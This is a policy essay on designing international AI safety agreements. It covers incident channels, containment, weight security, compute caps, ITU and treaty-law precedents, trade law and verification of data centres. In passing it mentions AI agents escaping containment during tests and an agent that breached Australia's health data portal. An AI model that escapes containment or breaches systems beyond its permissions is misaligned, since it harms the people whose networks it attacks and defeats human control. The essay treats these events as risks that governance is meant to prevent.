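The United States doubts that China would comply. One of Trump's advisers has said that the United States does not trust China and cannot verify its promises. The US government also accuses China of "aggressive, malicious" attempts to extract abilities from American models. Trump has long argued that rules would slow American companies and let China overtake them.

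The promise on military AI shows why verification is difficult. Outsiders cannot see whether a person approved an attack. Even if an officer did approve it, they might have had only a few seconds to accept a machine's recommendation. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, warned in VOA's report that commanders under pressure could come to rely on such recommendations unless governments define which decisions humans must make.

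How much verification an agreement needs depends on what the countries promise. A country that pauses a training run may fall behind if its rival cheats, but it gives up much less by warning of a runaway agent, and the warning is useful to the other side even if neither fully trusts the other. The two governments could therefore keep an incident channel separate from the chip dispute with little risk, while a joint limit on development would require far better monitoring than they have now.

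Samm Sacks, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, told the Associated Press before the September summit that a formal agreement might be nearly impossible, but that Trump and Xi could create political space by acknowledging the risks. Chris McGuire, a former official on the US National Security Council, told a panel that September's limited results may be close to the most the relationship allows. He thinks China is close enough behind the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, which makes it less willing to accept limits.

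Xi and Trump still met and discussed AI safety three days after the new restrictions on remote access. But both leaders also wanted to preserve their trade truce, so the meeting is weak evidence that safety talks could survive such restrictions without that incentive.

The AI talks are more vulnerable because they are part of the trade negotiations. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who negotiate on tariffs, also discussed the incident channel. They have the authority to make a deal and meet often, which probably helped get the subject onto the agenda. But if the trade talks broke down, the AI talks could stop too. China suspended arms-control talks with the United States in July 2024 because of American weapons sales to Taiwan, although the two subjects had little to do with each other.

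Triolo suggests that technical staff could run the channel through existing safety institutes, which would reduce this risk. The staff could keep exchanging warnings while ministers argued about chips, but only if both governments told them to keep answering. In February 2023, China's defence minister refused a call from his US counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

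## Drawing the line in an AI agreement

Governments can agree on an AI safety rule without settling disputes over access if they can write down everything the rule requires before they know who will get chips, models or markets. Rules on incident reporting, shared testing, containment and the security of model weights come close to meeting this condition. Limits on open release, training and compute do not, because they determine how much AI each state can have.

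### Seven provisions

| Provision | Basic duty | Can access stay undecided? |
|---|---|---|
| Incident notices | Warn other governments of serious accidents | Yes |
| Shared evaluation methods | Use agreed tests for dangerous abilities | Yes, if passing a test gives no right to sell |
| Containment of tests | Keep models under test off outside networks | Yes |
| Security of weights | Protect models from theft | Mostly |
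| Limits on open release | Keep some weights unpublished | No |
| Training thresholds | Report or stop training above a set amount of computation | For reporting, but not for a ceiling |
| Caps on compute | Limit the chips or processing speed in use | No |

An incident notice causes the sender some embarrassment and perhaps reveals a few technical details. Drafters must choose a deadline, define a serious incident and name a contact office in each capital, but they can do this without deciding who may buy chips.

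Two governments can adopt the same test for whether a model helps with cyberattacks and still disagree about whether a developer whose model passes may sell it abroad. The agreement should therefore set the testing method and leave rules on market entry to each state. For sensitive tests, such as those for biological and nuclear dangers, governments might agree on the format and scoring but each write their own questions.

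Most of the cost of containment falls in the states that host frontier developers, while everyone with a network benefits. Those states still have a reason to accept the rule, because an agent that escapes from a test can attack a local hospital as easily as a foreign one.

A requirement to secure model weights is less neutral than it looks, because it protects the leading developers' investment and hurts any state that had hoped to obtain a model by spying. No government is likely to raise that objection openly, though. An agreement can require states to guard their own models without also banning them from stealing other people's. The first promise is much easier to get, since intelligence agencies would resist a ban on theft and nobody could check compliance with it.

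### Rules that fix who is ahead

Countries that cannot afford to train a frontier model can download an open one and adapt it. A ban on publishing weights would leave them dependent on a few foreign companies that can raise prices or refuse service. It would also hurt developers that compete by giving models away and help those that sell access. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restricting access to models may undermine the safety it is meant to protect. The safety argument for limits is still serious, since nobody can recall published weights, but limits affect who can use the technology as well as how safely it is used.

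A training threshold can either trigger reporting or set a ceiling. If developers only have to report runs above the threshold, other governments learn that a large run is under way, but nobody has to stop. A ceiling bans larger runs, and it applies to states at different stages of AI development. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations and monitor those above 10²². The ceiling is about a twentieth of what GPT-4 took. The draft would also ban *post-training*, the further training that modifies a finished model, above 10²³ calculations. It acknowledges that governments cannot stop people from using weights that are already public.

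Aaron Scher, who helped write the draft, expects that companies could keep offering their existing models under such an agreement. A developer that had already passed the ceiling would then keep its best model, while a newcomer could not legally train one as capable. The draft is meant to prevent a catastrophe, not to protect incumbents, but a government that was behind would still see it as a ban on catching up.

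Raising the ceiling changes who benefits, so choosing the number is not a purely technical decision. In the four draft agreements with strict ceilings that *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares, the limits range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ calculations, a factor of 1,000. A ceiling just above the best current model barely constrains the leader for now and gives others time to catch up, whereas a very low one stops everyone while the leader is still ahead.

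Caps on compute most directly determine which states have an advantage. Suppose State A has 6 million advanced chips, State B has 2 million and State C has 100,000. A freeze would preserve A's lead. A limit of 2 million for every state would make A switch off 4 million chips and give C an allowance it can't afford to use in full. A limit based on population might put B ahead. Engineers can calculate the effects of each formula, but those calculations don't determine which one governments should accept.

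### Radio spectrum: a technical rule that awards a scarce resource

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, has dealt with a similar problem for decades. The ITU constitution gives it the job of allocating radio frequencies and registering their use "in order to avoid harmful interference" between countries. This aim is technical, but two satellites in neighbouring positions may interfere with each other if they use the same frequency, so a rule against interference has to determine which one may transmit.

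For most satellite services, a government files its plans with ITU and negotiates with governments whose systems might be affected. ITU then records the frequency in its Master Register, which gives the user international recognition and protection, according to SatNews (2026). Later applicants have to work around the recorded system. ITU calls the procedure "first come, first served", although a government must also negotiate and use the frequency to acquire the right.

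The rule encourages governments to file early. Forrester (2026), in *China files for 244,000 satellites with ITU*, puts the number of Chinese-made satellites in orbit at between 1,300 and 1,900. Anyone who wants the orbits and frequencies in China's filings must now coordinate with its plans, even if China has launched nothing under them. To keep its claim, China must launch 10% of the satellites within nine years of filing, half within 12 and all within 14. The state-run newspaper China Daily defended the filings in *Multiple satellite filings demonstrate transparency, responsibility and ambition* (2026), arguing that early movers can lock up orbits and leave latecomers severely constrained.

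Developing countries had the same worry long before China's filings. A 1988 conference therefore gave every ITU member a national allotment in certain satellite bands, as ITU explains in its history of the plans. Morozova, in *Spectrum Management / ITU-R*, describes these allotments as a counterweight to "first come, first served". They have no time limit, so a country can wait until it can build a satellite, but some frequencies may stay idle for years.

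A freeze on compute would work like first come, first served, and equal national caps would work like the allotments. Radio engineers had to choose between these rules because two stations on one frequency interfere, but two laboratories can train models at the same time without disturbing each other. Compute becomes scarce in this sense only when governments limit it, so they can leave the limit out of a first agreement.

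### An illustrative agreement

The following outline is only an illustration, and no government has proposed it. It has five parts:

1. A core text requires each party to report serious incidents within 72 hours, contain tests, protect weights and maintain a regulator with power to inspect developers. It enters into force after 20 ratifications, whether or not the other parts exist.
2. A standards annex contains the test methods, security levels and a compute threshold for reporting. An elected council amends it by a two-thirds vote, and changes take effect after six months unless a majority of parties object.
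3. Auditors check each party's regulator every three years and publish the results.
4. An optional access protocol covers chips, cloud computing and use of models. It has its own parties and its own conditions for entry into force.
5. A model bilateral text gives pairs of states standard clauses for their own deals.

The core text can enter into force without ratification by any particular state. If a particular state had to ratify, it could delay the whole agreement, as large shipowning states could under the tonnage requirement in shipping. The risk is that 20 states with no frontier developers could bring the agreement into force, though other states would then at least have working institutions to join. Incident notices could start before the agreement enters into force, because the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, the 1969 treaty on how treaties work, lets signatories apply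 part of a treaty provisionally.

As in aviation, a party could file a difference from an annex standard, but it would have to publish its reasons. It could not file one from the standards on incident notices or containment, since other states would bear much of the harm from a departure.

Military AI needs a compromise. Under the ITU constitution, members may run military radio installations as they like but should prevent interference as far as possible. The core text could similarly exempt military systems from audits but require a warning if one of them escaped control.

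The audits could avoid two weaknesses of ICAO's. They would report failure on an essential point, such as having no inspectors, separately from the average score, so a good average couldn't hide it. They would also follow a realistic schedule. With 60 parties, 15 of which host large developers or data centres, auditors would carry out five full audits and 15 short ones a year. Membership dues would pay for the audits, so they would not depend on the access protocol.

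The access protocol would be optional and open only to parties to the core. The bilateral text would include an ownership clause, a year's notice of termination and a procedure for safety complaints. It would also borrow a limit from Article 42 of the ITU constitution, which lets members make special arrangements as long as these don't cause technical harm to others. Two states could trade chips on any terms, but they could not release each other from the duty to warn everyone else.

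The outline leaves out limits on open release, training and compute. States with leading developers could negotiate those separately, probably with some compensation for the states that gave up the most. Without these limits, the core text would not stop anyone from building a dangerous model, so people who think the main danger lies in building one at all would find the agreement inadequate.

### Keeping an access dispute out of the core

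The Vienna Convention explains why separate texts are safer than separate chapters. Under Article 44, a state with legal grounds for ending or suspending a treaty must normally apply them to the whole treaty. If the grounds concern only certain clauses, it can drop those clauses alone, provided that:

- the rest of the treaty can operate without them
- accepting them was not an essential basis of the other parties' consent to the treaty as a whole
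- it would not be unjust to continue with the rest.

Suppose a single treaty combined safety rules with a promise of chips from a named factory, and a disaster permanently destroyed the factory. The supplier could claim that supply had become impossible. But if the buyers had joined mainly to get chips, the supply clauses would be an essential basis of their consent, and the supplier could not drop only those clauses. It would have to end or leave the whole treaty, including the safety rules. A clause declaring the two parts separable would help, but putting them in separate treaties would avoid most of the argument.

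Article 60 deals with *material breach*, which means rejecting a treaty without legal grounds or violating a provision essential to its purpose. If a supplier broke a combined treaty by stopping its chip exports, a specially affected state could suspend all or part of the treaty between the two of them, and so stop sending the supplier incident notices. Under the illustrative agreement, stopping exports would breach only the access protocol.

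Another part of Article 60 lets any party suspend a treaty for itself if one state's breach radically changes the position of every party. Breaching a ceiling on training would probably qualify, because the other states could not be expected to keep to the ceiling while one exceeded it, but sending an incident notice late would not. Putting the ceiling in the core text would therefore put the warning system at risk of collapse whenever a state breached the ceiling.

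Separate treaties still don't give complete protection, because general international law allows an injured state to take *countermeasures*, which can include withholding what it owes under another treaty. The core text should therefore prohibit countermeasures that interrupt incident notices. Article 60 of the Vienna Convention allows this kind of special rule. The United States has never ratified the convention but accepts many of its rules as customary law.

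### Trade-law limits on import bans

World Trade Organization (WTO) rules generally forbid members from banning imports from one another or treating one member's goods worse than another's. An agreement that required its parties to refuse goods from uncertified states would need an exception. The main candidates are the exceptions for measures necessary to protect human life or health and for measures to protect essential security.

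The most useful precedent is the WTO complaint by India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand against a US ban on shrimp from countries that the United States had not certified as protecting sea turtles from fishing nets. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted the aim of protecting turtles but ruled against the way the ban worked, because the United States had demanded essentially its own programme and had negotiated seriously with only some of the countries affected. The United States then accepted other methods that were comparably effective and offered talks, and the Appellate Body upheld the revised ban in 2001.

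An AI certificate could follow the same pattern and depend on whether a state's regulation achieves the required result, even if its methods differ. A ban on a dangerous model would be easier to defend than a ban on a pump designed with an uncertified model, since the pump may be safe. Access to a model over the internet is usually a service, and WTO duties on services depend partly on which sectors each member has promised to open.

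The parties could agree not to bring WTO complaints against each other, but they could not remove a non-party's WTO rights, because Article 34 of the Vienna Convention prevents a treaty from imposing duties on a state without its consent. A government might instead rely on the security exception. The United States holds that each state may judge its own security needs, but a WTO panel decided in 2019 that it could review such claims. The Appellate Body has had too few judges to hear appeals since December 2019, so a government that loses can block the ruling by appealing. Trade law is therefore a weaker restraint in practice than in its text, though the other side may still retaliate.

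### The arithmetic of compliance

A state that cares only about material costs complies if

chance of detection × loss from the sanction > cost of compliance.

State D in the table imports nearly all its advanced chips, and State E makes its own. The figures are invented and cover one year.

| | State D | State E |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of compliance | $3 billion | $3 billion |
| Loss if foreign chips stop | $12 billion | $2 billion |
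| Expected loss at a 40% chance of detection | $4.8 billion | $0.8 billion |
| Chance of detection needed to deter a breach | More than 25% | No chance is high enough |

State D complies because an expected loss of $4.8 billion exceeds the $3 billion it would save by breaking the rule. State E does not comply, because it would lose only $2 billion in chips even if inspectors were certain to catch it.

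The calculation for D assumes that suppliers would stop selling. If they would stop only half the time, because they want the revenue or D is an ally, D's expected loss falls to $2.4 billion and it breaks the rule too. The first year of an embargo may also cost D less than $12 billion, since the chips it already has keep working. *The Open-Weight Paradox* notes that an international body could not impose export controls itself and would need states to act together.

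The cost of complying with a rule matters as much as the sanction for breaking it. If compliance cost only $0.5 billion a year, the chip threat would be enough to make E comply as well. A government might accept containment or incident notices at that price, but a cap that kept it from overtaking a rival would cost it far more.

The leading AI powers resemble E, for different reasons. The United States depends on foreign suppliers, including the Dutch company ASML and the Taiwanese company TSMC, which makes almost all advanced logic chips, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. But Taiwan and the Netherlands depend on American military protection, so they would be very unlikely to stop supplies over a failed audit. China already cannot buy the best American chips, so suppliers have little left to withdraw.

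Publicity is another possible penalty. It costs little and needs no agreement among suppliers. The World Internet Conference report proposes continuously assessing how states participate, with the results affecting their international reputation. An unfavorable audit could worry a developer's customers and insurers even if its government ignored the criticism.

Reciprocity works well for incident notices, because other states can stop sending warnings to a state that stops sending its own. It is useless for containment, because no sensible government would respond to another state's escaped agent by letting one of its own escape. For a limit on training, reciprocity means resuming the restricted training, which may deter a rival but removes the safety benefit.

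Governments can also refuse to recognise a state's certificates. Developers in that state would then have to repeat their tests for each market they want to enter. *Treaty-Following AI* suggests that middle powers could make access to their markets conditional on AI agents meeting certain standards. This still links safety to access, but each government controls its own market and can enforce the condition without anyone else's chips.

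If refused certificates cost State E $4 billion in foreign sales and lost cooperation cost it another $2 billion, its total possible loss would rise from $2 billion to $8 billion. At a 40% chance of detection, the expected loss would be $3.2 billion, just above the cost of compliance. That margin would disappear if one large market kept accepting E's certificates.

### What inspectors can detect

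The chance of detecting a violation varies greatly between rules. Victims of a serious incident often discover it themselves, and auditors can later check whether the responsible state sent a warning. For containment and weight security, inspectors can visit known companies. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes physical inspection of data centres as usable now, although it is labour-intensive and cannot monitor a site continuously. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) suggests stationing full-time auditors inside high-risk AI organisations, as the US nuclear regulator has done at power plants since 1978.

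*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check the use of thousands of chips over several months. Three rely on technology: security features inside chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies. Governments could start using these human sources with little preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work against a determined state. The technical methods could eventually give stronger evidence without exposing a company's models, but a state could probably evade the current versions.

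Recent research is filling some of these gaps. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record the data entering and leaving a group of AI chips, which would give inspectors raw evidence of what the chips had done. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) recommends checks on exported chips, including live video tours in which an auditor directs the camera through a data centre. The paper presents them as a trial for wider agreements. China might be less enthusiastic about the checks, because their immediate purpose is to enforce American export controls.

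Caps and ceilings are much harder to verify because inspectors must also find undeclared data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten measure data centres in Nvidia H100 chips. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and has large cooling equipment that satellites can usually spot. A site with 1,000 can look like a hospital or supermarket, and 100 fit in a 12-metre container. One image classifier they cite found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. If a state actively hides a site, even 10,000 to 100,000 chips might escape notice.

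A low ceiling on training is therefore harder to enforce than a high one, although a high ceiling permits more powerful models. If each H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, a hidden site with 1,000 of them would reach 10²⁴ calculations in about 29 days but would need almost eight years to reach 10²⁶.

Restrictions on research would be harder still. Scher cites a finding that developers used fewer than eight H100s, or the equivalent, to create about half of the algorithmic improvements in two leading models. He knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small. He notes that states have never used their right under the Chemical Weapons Convention to demand a short-notice inspection of any site. Governments might likewise hesitate to use strong inspection powers in an AI agreement.

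The rules that allocate advantage are the hardest to verify and give states the most reason to cheat. Leaving them out of the core makes its promises easier to check, but a secret laboratory could still ignore the containment rule until something escaped.

### Would the leaders write the standards for themselves?

States with frontier developers have most of the people who know how to test frontier models, so they would dominate the technical committees even if every state had one vote. According to the World Internet Conference report, only seven of the UN's 193 members had taken part in all seven major AI governance initiatives of recent years, and 118 had taken part in none. The report also warns that standards led by developed countries raise costs for countries that develop later.

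Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Position* that standards can become trade barriers when large firms control them, when they require proprietary tools, or when small firms cannot afford to comply. If an agreed set of tests cost $5 million, it would take 0.05% of annual revenue for a developer with sales of $10 billion, but 10% for one with sales of $50 million.

Wasi and colleagues recommend open standards, cheap ways to comply, and public examples of working software. The standards annex could require free test software and apply the expensive tests only above a compute threshold. Wasi and colleagues also propose a machine-readable label for AI systems that covers bias, energy use and the origin of data. The label might help with the format of reports, but it does not measure the dangers that a frontier safety agreement would address.

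These measures would not remove the leaders' influence. A council could still adopt a test that suited the products of the companies that designed it, and a smaller state might lack the expertise to notice. The right to file differences offers some protection, since a state that finds a standard unfair can publish its reasons and use another method, though other governments could still refuse its certificates. The danger is much greater with caps and limits on open release, which may directly exclude rivals. This is another reason to keep those provisions out of an annex that a two-thirds majority can amend.

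### What would a state without chips gain?

A country with no frontier developer would get warnings, a vote on standards and the right to join the access protocol. Warnings have some value even to bystanders, as Australia found when an American company's agent breached its health data portal. Such a country would also have light duties, because it would have few tests to contain and no frontier weights to guard.

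But the country could get many of these benefits without joining. Containment in California or Shanghai protects non-members too, and a government that learned of a runaway agent would be unwise not to warn a non-member whose networks the agent could use. If membership adds benefits worth 2 and costs 3 in dues and staff, the country loses 1 by joining, like State C in Case 2. Free audits and training worth another 2 would turn this into a gain of 1. Such help would cost other members much less than supplying advanced chips.

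Some states would still refuse to join unless they received chips. If they have no large data centres, their absence would do little immediate harm to the technical layer. A state that hosts foreign data centres has more leverage, and a supplier would probably have to offer it a bilateral deal to get it to join.

A combined treaty may also promise these states more than it delivers. *Treaty-Following AI* identifies enforcing promises to share AI's benefits over time as one of the main obstacles to agreements on advanced AI. Suppose State C values promised access at 5 but sees only a 40% chance that the supplier will keep the promise. The promise is then worth 2, and the value of the package falls from 4 to 1. If the supplier broke its promise, C could suspend its own safety duties in response, but a state with no frontier developer has very few such duties to suspend.
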